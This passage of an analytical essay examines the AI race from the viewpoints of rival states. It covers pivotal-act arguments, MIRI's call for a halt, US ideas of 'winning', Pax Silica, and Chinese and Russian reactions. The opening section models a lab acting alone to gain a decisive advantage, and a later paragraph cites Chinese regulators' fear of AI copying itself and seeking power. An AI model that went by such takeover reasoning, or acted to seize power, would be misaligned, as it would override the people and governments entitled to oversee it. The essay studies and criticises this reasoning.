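Defenders can argue that an act which prevents extinction also saves people who were never asked. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1 and ordinary survival as 0. Let *q* be the chance of extinction if nobody acts, *r* the chance that the act itself causes extinction, and *s* the loss, between 0 and 1, from surviving permanently under someone else's control. The laboratory would control the result, so its *s* is about 0 and the act is worthwhile for it whenever *r* is less than *q*. For a rival, the act is worthwhile only if *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* is less than *q*.

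If *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the laboratory compares 0.2 with 0.5 and goes ahead. The rival compares 0.6 with 0.5 and would rather the act not happen. The two sides agree on every probability and still disagree about the act. Rulers who would lose office might also set *s* higher than their citizens would. If *q* rises to 0.9, even the rival prefers the act. The justification for the act therefore depends mostly on Yudkowsky's belief that extinction is the likely default. But a rival who shared that belief would have reason to agree in advance, and the laboratory would have less need to act alone. Yudkowsky answers that governments won't act in time even on dangers they understand.

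Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition is that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew and understood more. This would provide only hypothetical consent, and a rival would have to trust the developer's account of what humanity would want.

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, is wary of this style of reasoning, noting that there were plausible arguments from consequences both for joining the Manhattan Project and for dropping the bombs on Japan. He prefers to ask which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt, including those who turn out to be wrong. A rule that any group may act once it sincerely believes its AI is safe and its aims are good does badly on this test. The calculation that made careless developers frightening applies here too. If ten groups followed the rule, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance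 of being mistaken, the chance of at least one mistaken act would be about 65 per cent.

One of Critch's commenters proposed almost exactly that rule. He suggested that good people who happen to get an AI capable of a pivotal act should use it, and that other good people should be equally happy whichever of them succeeds. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic terms. The suggestion might reduce racing among laboratories whose staff know one another, but it would permit both Washington and Beijing to carry out a pivotal act, since each government could sincerely consider itself good.

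### MIRI turns to governments

By 2024 MIRI itself was asking for an international agreement. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the institute now wanted the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better and could keep it out of malicious or careless hands. If governments were not yet willing to halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

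Bourgon wrote that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in solutions relying on aligned AI because such an agreement was so obviously difficult. The institute had since lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because its own research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

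MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same two reasons and said that the pause would have to last "a very long time". That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

These reasons are about what might work. Bourgon did not say that MIRI now shared Critch's worry about alarming outsiders, or that acting without their consent would be wrong. A rival government might therefore wonder whether MIRI would change its mind again if alignment began to look easier. Even so, the new strategy gives that government a role that a pivotal act does not, because Beijing would have to agree to the terms of a worldwide halt, or at least be unable to resist them.

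## What do governments mean when they promise to win the AI race?

While MIRI was asking governments to halt AI development, American officials of both parties were promising to win an AI race against China. They have meant different things by winning, and the difference matters to rivals. A country that loses most of the world's cloud customers can regain them later, but it may never be able to catch up with a state that reaches a decisive advantage first.

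### Being first

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea, dates American fears of losing to 2017. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. As Transformer words it, that goal leaves room for other leaders. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS nevertheless described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

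In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared enough for the AI race. Its members, many of them from the technology industry, asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. For the commission, winning mostly meant military strength and technological leadership that would benefit Americans, and none of these measures offered China anything.

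The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer reports that three ideas then spread among officials: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Winning now meant reaching AGI before China and using chip controls to slow China down. In January 2025, Biden's senior aides told the news site Axios that every move had been calculated to keep China from reaching AGI first. This is the closest American policy has come to adopting Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage as its goal.

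The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 also wanted the United States to develop AGI first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made the same comparison in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. The commission's proposal was named after a bomb programme, so a foreign government would have had little reason to see it as a friendly offer.

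### Selling to everyone

Several of Donald Trump's advisers rejected the premise behind Biden's policy. Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, cloud services and models that other products depend on, so Sacks was describing market share and the power to set standards.

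The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", uses grander language. According to its first line, the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's methods are mostly commercial: wide adoption of American technology, fewer regulations, and faster approval of data centres and other infrastructure. It also speeds up government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. A foreign reader could reasonably see it as an export strategy or a bid for supremacy. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

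The two meanings of winning lead to opposite chip policies. Refusing to sell advanced chips to China makes sense if winning means reaching AGI, because every chip sold helps a rival get there. But if winning means market share, refusing to sell pushes Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, so Sacks preferred to have Chinese AI running on American ones. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, agreed with him. Selling would give China more hardware, but it would also make China depend on a supplier that could stop selling.

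By November 2026, Washington had not settled whether to sell chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling them, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

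### A coalition that does not mention winning

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, including semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. The name echoes Pax Romana, the peace that Rome kept among the peoples it ruled. Ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration in full, along with the State Department's statement.

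The signatories do not mention a race, victory or dominance. They agree to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They define sensitive technology as technology whose acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and propose five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to security. The text adds no export controls and refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies".

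The signatories name their own peoples as the beneficiaries. The preamble mentions mutually beneficial access to new technology, but the document doesn't describe how a state outside the group could earn that access. In this respect it offers a rival less than Amodei's entente, whose last step allowed an adversary to come to terms. The signatories don't define "hostile actors" or name China, but Beijing complained about "exclusive groupings" the next day.

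Some of the dependence that worries the signatories is real. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share of the critical minerals supply chain at about 60 per cent of mining, 90 per cent of processing and 94 per cent of permanent magnet manufacturing. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip restrictions. A coalition that only wanted to protect itself from such bans would have good reason to look for other suppliers.

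The American government took a more pointed step on the day of the signing, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Tseng, who reported the rule for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely critical of the Chinese government, describes a test based on where a company has its headquarters. Such a test would affect a Chinese hospital-software company as well as an arms manufacturer. Anthropic had asked in May for this loophole to be closed, and Amodei asked again in September. Washington thus adopted some of the entente strategy's coercive measures without the offer that was supposed to accompany them.

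### The case for Pax Silica

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and former State Department adviser, defends the Pax Silica coalition in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). He notes that no country can make advanced AI alone. American companies design the chips, but they need Taiwan to manufacture them, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits and Japan for specialty chemicals. Pax Silica gives such countries a stake in one another's success. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, although diplomats had struggled for decades to bring them to the same table. By June, fifteen countries had signed, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

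Fedasiuk anticipates the objection that trade has often failed to keep the peace. He replies that AI is a shared construction project lasting decades, which is harder to abandon than ordinary trade. A country that builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models will face "switching costs that persist for decades". He means this as reassurance, because partners who cannot easily leave have reason to stay friendly. But their dependence would also give Washington leverage over them, and the San Francisco signatories had just agreed to guard against undue economic leverage from outsiders. Fedasiuk sees some of this danger and warns that treating partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders" would produce a backlash.

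He offers rivals less. He expects AI developed in autocracies to help governments censor and repress, and he wants democracies to supply the rest of the world with tools that empower individuals, including encrypted channels for dissidents. This resembles Amodei's information war, and a ruling party would probably see both the same way.

Partners can't be sure of their share either. Five days after the declaration, Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Digi24's *Trump, despre trilaterala istorică de la Shenzhen* ("Trump on the historic three-way meeting in Shenzhen") reports that he threatened an enormous tax on those that did. Fedasiuk had listed energy and capital as the Gulf states' contributions to the project, but the energy is of little use if the data centres have to be in America. Hosting a project can also be unpopular. *US,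 Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### "Whoever wins SI wins"

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Trump used his slogan for the competition in a speech in Phoenix on 4 December, at the start of work on a new factory for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He said that America would remain the SI superpower of the world "because whoever wins SI wins", and that it had a good lead and would keep it (transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns*, 2026).

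He never explained what the winner wins. Most of the speech was about jobs, tariffs and factories. He said TSMC's projects would create 111,000 jobs and that America had been losing the "chip race" when he took office, so winning could mean having the factories. Speaking to reporters the same day, he called the chip the most powerful weapon in the world and then repeated the slogan, according to the Russian news agency Prime. One country's victory is a danger to the others if SI is a weapon rather than an industry, where there can be many winners.

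Trump does claim that others will benefit. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November, he said that Americans had invented SI and that it opened extraordinary opportunities for prosperity to people all over the world, Interfax-Ukraine reports. He used this to argue against any "globalist" regulation that might control or restrain the technology. But he proposed no way for other countries to claim a share of the benefits and ruled out giving an international body a say, so people elsewhere would have to rely on the benefits spreading by themselves. His agreement with Xi Jinping to set "joint guardrails" was bilateral, and no details were announced.

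The slogan that whoever wins SI wins also contains no reason to prefer an American victory. If a Chinese leader believes it, they should try to win too.

### Who pressed the story on Washington

Technology companies invoked a race with China for years, often while asking the government for something. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that you can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that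 would have required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Another group was more worried about AGI itself. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to people who had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and in the White House science office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. This part of the account is more credible because it criticises the funder's own circle.

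The story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe their own warnings. But the record helps explain why such different policies have all been called winning. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, Anthropic wanted to stop the sales, and both could say their policy was how America would win.

### Is China in the same race?

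Transformer argues that Washington has misread what China is trying to do. China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry in response to pressing concerns about growth and an ageing population. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. Officials at China's main economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

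Published plans would not reveal a secret AGI programme, so the absence of one from those plans is weak evidence that none exists. The lack of a concerted government effort to centralise compute is stronger evidence, because a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would need one. Still, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A Chinese company might succeed without a state plan, and the state could then take an interest.

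Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no finish line. He distinguishes between a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that never ends and depends on who adopts whose technology. He thinks Washington is investing in the first two while China competes in the others. Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price.

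Graylin also gives figures to support the argument that slow adoption helps a follower. Certifying a model for classified American military use can take over 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. A government could waive certification in an emergency, but Graylin replies that the advantage would then be useful only if the government launched an all-out attack with an untested system, and that China would retaliate.

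Graylin's alternative model of the competition is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag feeds each hunter for four weeks, a hare feeds one for a week, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If a hunter thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, hunting the stag yields an expected 4*p* weeks of food, against one week for the hare. The stag is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above a quarter, so even limited trust is enough for cooperation. Graylin thinks the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares.

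The stag hunt analogy assumes that no country can catch the stag alone, which Washington's planners deny. If one country could build superintelligence by itself and use it to dominate the other, each would have to fear that the other would do so. Graylin allows for this in part by treating national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but may cooperate for the sake of later ones. He recommends tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. That works only if there is always another round in which to punish cheating, and a country with a permanent advantage would never face that punishment.

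## How are these plans read in Beijing?

American plans to win the race usually assume that China's leaders also think AI could bring a decisive advantage and would take it if they could. Chinese texts are the obvious place to check this, but people write them for different reasons. Foreign ministry statements show which position the government will defend in public, but reveal little about what officials expect. State media show which arguments the authorities are willing to spread. Scholars have more room to disagree, and because some talk regularly to ministries, their work gives a rough idea of the opinions that reach the leadership. Engineers and company analysts know most about what the models can do, but they also have customers and investors to think about. Nobody in these groups can safely welcome an "eternal 1991" in print, because that would mean welcoming the end of Communist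 Party rule.

### The official position

In June 2026 a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Western claims that the AI race had become a Chinese-American fight for supremacy, according to the state news agency Xinhua. She replied that major countries should not own AI and that contest and rivalry should not dominate it, according to the English text in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). On 16 November, the day after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, she was asked whether it would affect the coming summit between Xi and Trump, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai reports. On the summit, she said only that the two sides were in contact. She also called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that countries should neither draw ideological lines nor form closed, exclusive circles.

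Mao objected to the club and did not discuss what its members intend to do with their lead. She didn't accuse them of planning to dominate China or of making false promises, but a summit was close, so she had reason to be mild. Her principle that no country should own AI applies whatever the owner's intentions, so it rules out Amodei's entente and would also rule out a Chinese lead. A country that is behind gives up very little by holding this principle.

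Officials are blunter when they write for a domestic audience. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to China's political, institutional and ideological security. He complained that hostile forces use generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale.

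Amodei hopes that AI will help democracies win the information war and give dissidents an expert adviser in their pockets. Chen describes much the same prospect as a threat. A party security minister would probably list political security first whatever the subject, so Chen's doing so proves little. But the entente strategy offers nothing to calm this fear, and part of the strategy depends on the fear being justified.

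### Questioning the motive

Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, responded to Anthropic's *2028* paper within a month. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), its staff reporters argued that the paper was lobbying presented as research. They claimed that Anthropic wanted to improve its image by describing Chinese models as copies that depend on American chips, to get Washington to hold back its competitors, and to sell more abroad with the government promoting American AI. As evidence of anxiety, they cited a price comparison in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to run as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. They also noted that Anthropic had been hiring geopolitical analysts for up to $295,000 a year.

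The reporters write that they are "setting aside the merits of these proposals". Anthropic's main reasons for fearing a Chinese lead were surveillance in Xinjiang, the danger of AI-assisted repression and the missing safety evaluations. The article mentions none of these, so someone who knew the paper only from the article would think it was about a trade dispute.

The suspicion of commercial motives is partly reasonable. American companies have long invoked China when asking for something, and Anthropic would profit from weaker competitors. But commercial interest does not explain well why Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned customers anywhere in the world. An argument for a democratic lead could also be correct even if it is self-interested.

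Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes almost the opposite view of the company. In an August interview published by Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she describes Anthropic as a firm that puts more weight on safety and holds that short-term revenue must not come before American strategic advantage. Chinese officials would probably find this interpretation more worrying. Beijing could strike a deal with a firm that only wanted money, but it has much less to offer one that sincerely believes China must stay behind.

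The same newspaper attacked the San Francisco Declaration in November, in Chinese and then in English. In the longer Chinese commentary, published in Science and Technology Daily on 24 November, Zhang Mengran argues that the signatories are turning a supply chain into a tool of strategic competition. Zhang also cites Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which in January called the founding Pax Silica declaration a non-binding statement of intent and a political signal. That description weakens the English version's charge of "blockading the AI supply chain", because a statement of intent does not itself restrict anyone's supplies.

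Zhang then argues that the stronger a country's technology, the more it should provide open, stable and predictable public goods, instead of using its advantage to hold back other countries' development. This standard accepts that a country may lead, and asks it to share without conditions. Amodei's coalition would not meet the standard, because it would share in return for political support. But Zhang adds that China will not give up the initiative in key links to others, which suggests that even a generous leader would not persuade China to depend on it.

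The English text that appeared a day later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), contains neither the standard nor the promise to keep the initiative. The editors may have cut them for length, since the text is only a few short paragraphs. Still, foreign readers received the complaint about exclusion but not what China would do about it.

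### Containment under three presidents

Cai argues that American policy towards Chinese AI has rested on the same premise under three administrations, that China is the most important strategic competitor in the field. The methods have expanded from sanctions on single companies such as Huawei to Biden's chip controls and then to Trump's export drive. Cai describes at length how Nvidia, Anthropic, Meta and departments in Washington disagree, but she thinks they disagree only about how to compete and what losses to accept.

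In Cai's account, Amodei's conditional offer and David Sacks's export drive differ only in method. She doesn't discuss what either would give China, and this omission matters more than a rebuttal would, because she specializes in American policy and clearly follows the arguments closely.

She thinks American pressure could eventually force China to build better technology of its own, but that this would be slow and expensive, and that badly directed investment might make the gap permanent. She points out that Moonshot admits in its technical report on Kimi K3 that the model lags behind the best American systems.

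Cai's proposals for cooperation are modest. The two governments could affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, agree on common ways to test whether AI agents deviate from their instructions, notify each other of serious accidents, and refrain from using AI to attack hospitals or power grids. Neither would have to reveal its most sensitive technology. None of these steps requires either country to have a lead in AI, whereas Anthropic argued in May that such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead.

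Di Dongsheng, who teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks to officials, addresses the idea of a decisive advantage more directly. His September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, translated by the newsletter Sinification, compares American laboratories to Daoists seeking immortality. He writes that they believe a general model will one day have a sudden moment of enlightenment, surpass the best experts in every field and then improve itself faster and faster. He calls the result a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one through superior technology. This is close to Bostrom's concept, which Di understands well but doesn't believe in.

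He suspects that capability will keep approaching this point without reaching it, and that the dream mainly comforts an American technology industry that China is overtaking. He expects the investment bubble to burst before 2030. Some of his evidence is now out of date, such as the companies that found AI made their programmers slower. He was writing seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

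Di proposes spreading cheap, open Chinese models through developing countries with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure. He calls this "land-grabbing" and would accept losses to do it. Cai says China should help other countries have more choices, and should not replace their dependence on America with dependence on China. Both are established scholars, so a foreign government that read only one of them could find support for either an alarming or a reassuring view of Chinese aims.

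### Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems first. For Chinese observers, this was a small example of a benevolent lead, in which one company had a dangerous capability, promised to use it for protection, and chose whom to protect.

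Many early reactions were sympathetic. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated responses, notes that some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" and that Chinese programmers like it anyway. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the restricted release as a high-stakes bet on responsible AI, arguing that the company had to publicise the threat to get people to act but could have caused a disaster by sharing the model. A security researcher, also pseudonymous, told another outlet that the main danger was that attacks would no longer require expertise, and that it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

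Founder Park, a sister publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. Its writer imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations would soon have the same capability, that Mythos would protect any upright company that shared Anthropic's values, and that customers should now wire the money. Anthropic would then rank them by payment and by an internal score of how well their values aligned. The joke is aimed at businesses and doesn't mention China, but any conditional promise of protection has the same weakness, because the protector decides who deserves it and has reason to exaggerate the threat.

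The joke rested on an argument about how a lead becomes permanent. Chinese laboratories have kept close partly because American companies sold access to their best models. If the companies stop selling access, Chinese laboratories can no longer train on those models' outputs and will find it harder even to learn how the models solve problems. The writer hoped that AI was not yet good enough for withholding them to work, and that companies would still need to sell their best models to make money.

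China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC noted that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government services use many of the same open-source programs in which Mythos had found serious flaws. They concluded that members of Glasswing could learn about these flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese security firms would have to find them unaided and would stay exposed for longer. The analysts perhaps overstate the exclusion, because anybody can install a published repair to open-source software. But attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw, so those who hear about it last are in the most danger.

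By August the worry had reached the government. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies, added that American AI companies could collect customer data and pass it to their government or military. Chen's September article named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

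The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* calls it ironic that China, the loudest champion of open AI, is most afraid of a closed American model, Mythos. The two positions seem consistent, since a government that cannot inspect or use a model has good reason both to fear it and to argue that such models should be open. The stronger objection to China's position is that Beijing might restrict a Chinese equivalent of Mythos in the same way.

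Officials were planning a response in case Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. The options included sanctions and a place on a restricted list, neither of which would hurt Anthropic much because it does not do business in China. Bloomberg's sources also said that Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States. Officials may therefore have had reasons both to play down the concern in public and to let a foreign news agency hear about it.

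Anthropic's restrictions on its next model, Fable 5, strengthened the impression that China was the target. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that experts expected the restrictions to hold back Chinese laboratories, even after Anthropic backed down on part of the plan in response to complaints from researchers around the world.

### What Chinese readers get to see

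Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of them took no position for or against the essay they discussed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* each drew more than 20 articles, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* drew 13. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence, drew only six, although it bears more directly than the others on how a rival should respond to a bid for dominance. A state-backed think tank was among the few to discuss it.

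Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Among sources on *The Adolescence of Technology*, the share was 18 per cent, or about four articles. The financial outlet Wall Street News translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

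Duff thinks editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals remain accessible in mainland China and some sources discuss the passages about China. He also suggests that readers care more about technology than geopolitics. Readers of these summaries would learn that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, but often not that he wants to keep China behind. The neutral tone is therefore weak evidence that Chinese readers accept his plan, because most of the articles did not describe it.

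Duff reads his results as good news for safety, and here the evidence is better. Chinese engineers and journalists are hearing the arguments about loss of control and taking them seriously. Two prominent academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, joined a panel on existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April. Some foreigners suspect that Chinese experts express such concerns only to slow the West down. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* addresses this by relying mostly on Chinese sources, many of them speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. If these were propaganda, they would mainly have persuaded the Chinese public that AI is dangerous.

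Translation also introduces bias. Newsletters choose articles that will interest Western readers, so a professor who predicts a land grab is more likely to appear in English than one who thinks AI is a matter for the ministry of industry. ChinaTalk's editors used Claude to draft translations of Chinese writers' opinions of Claude, then corrected the drafts.

### Does Beijing believe in a decisive advantage?

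Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, agrees with Transformer that China's policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In testimony to a congressional committee in April, Chan (2026) said Chinese companies were competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead. He also noted that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If China's government believed that the first to reach AGI would rule everyone else, it would presumably be trying harder to close that gap.

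One objection is that China says it doesn't want a race because it lacks the resources to run one. Chan accepts that necessity explains part of the strategy, because export controls and a shortage of capital make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. But in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he notes that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, which suggests that the strategy is partly a choice.

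Suppose officials put a probability *p* on someone gaining a decisive advantage through AI, expect a loss *D* if a rival gains it, and think the imported chips would reduce the danger by a fraction *m*. They should buy the chips if *p* × *m* × *D* is greater than the harm they expect from relying on an American supplier. *D* is enormous, since it includes losing control of their own country, so refusing the chips suggests that they think *p* is small. They may instead think *m* is small, because Washington could stop the sales again at any time. The decision is still better evidence of their views than a published plan, because refusing the chips meant giving something up.

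China has also shown that it can run a crash programme when it considers one necessary. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project. Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. The government chose chips over AGI for its great national effort, which suggests that AGI is not its priority, but a government that wanted AGI and expected a long contest would need its own chips first.

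Chinese military writers come much closer to the American view. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers work for military institutes, universities or defence companies. The paper finds great admiration for American military AI, and anxiety about falling behind that led most writers to call for urgent action. They wanted to catch up, and few discussed overtaking the United States.

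In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng, of the army's National Defence University, argued that a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. He said a country can catch up in mechanised warfare by buying better equipment, and in networked warfare by investing over time. But with intelligent systems, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Aschenbrenner popularised the same idea in Washington eight years later. Hu and his colleagues were alarmed by the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technology, and by the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the best human players of Go.

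These articles are not official policy, and the sample favours enthusiasts because sceptics write fewer articles with military AI in the title. Even so, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could damage the armed forces. The sample also ends just as ChatGPT appeared. Neither this study nor Duff's used interviews or surveys, so both show only what people published, not what they believed.

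Chinese regulators take seriously one premise of the case for a decisive advantage. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* ("China prepares for AI to break loose"), a Swedish article that relays Reuters, reports that in its September 2024 safety framework, the Cyberspace Administration could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. In the 2025 version, it added that an AI might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. An American who expects such a leap may conclude that the United States must achieve it first, but the Chinese regulators concluded that developers must prevent loss of control. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control. However, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new track for rivalry between great powers.

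The leadership probably thinks that AI matters a great deal for military and economic power but does not organise its policy around a single moment when one side wins. Cai's view is similar. She says that no one settles AI competition once and for all, but insists that chips, computing power and military uses remain scarce and strategic. The published evidence doesn't rule out that a minority of officials share Hu's fear.

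If this is right, the entente's bargain looks worse from Beijing than Amodei intends. A government that doubts AI will soon transform medicine and growth will place little value on its share of the benefits, but it would still be giving up an industry its economic plans depend on. Because the chip controls are already in force, it would see present penalties and a distant, doubtful reward, and would have good reason to call the plan containment.

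A rival that doubts AI could bring either the promised benefits or domination is easier to reassure, as Patell and Guest noted, but harder to tempt. If it came to believe both were possible, it would be easier to tempt and harder to reassure. That change could come quickly. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials in Beijing were already asking what models like it might do to China.

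## How are they read in Moscow, in allied capitals and elsewhere?

Chinese officials worried about what models like Mythos might do to China. In June 2026, America's allies found themselves worrying instead about losing access to such models. The Russian government has said less about particular models and more about the danger of a Western monopoly.

### Moscow

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable", and that Russia would share its know-how with everyone if it became the leader. Fortune (2017) noted that some outlets took the first remark as a plan for Russia to take over the world.

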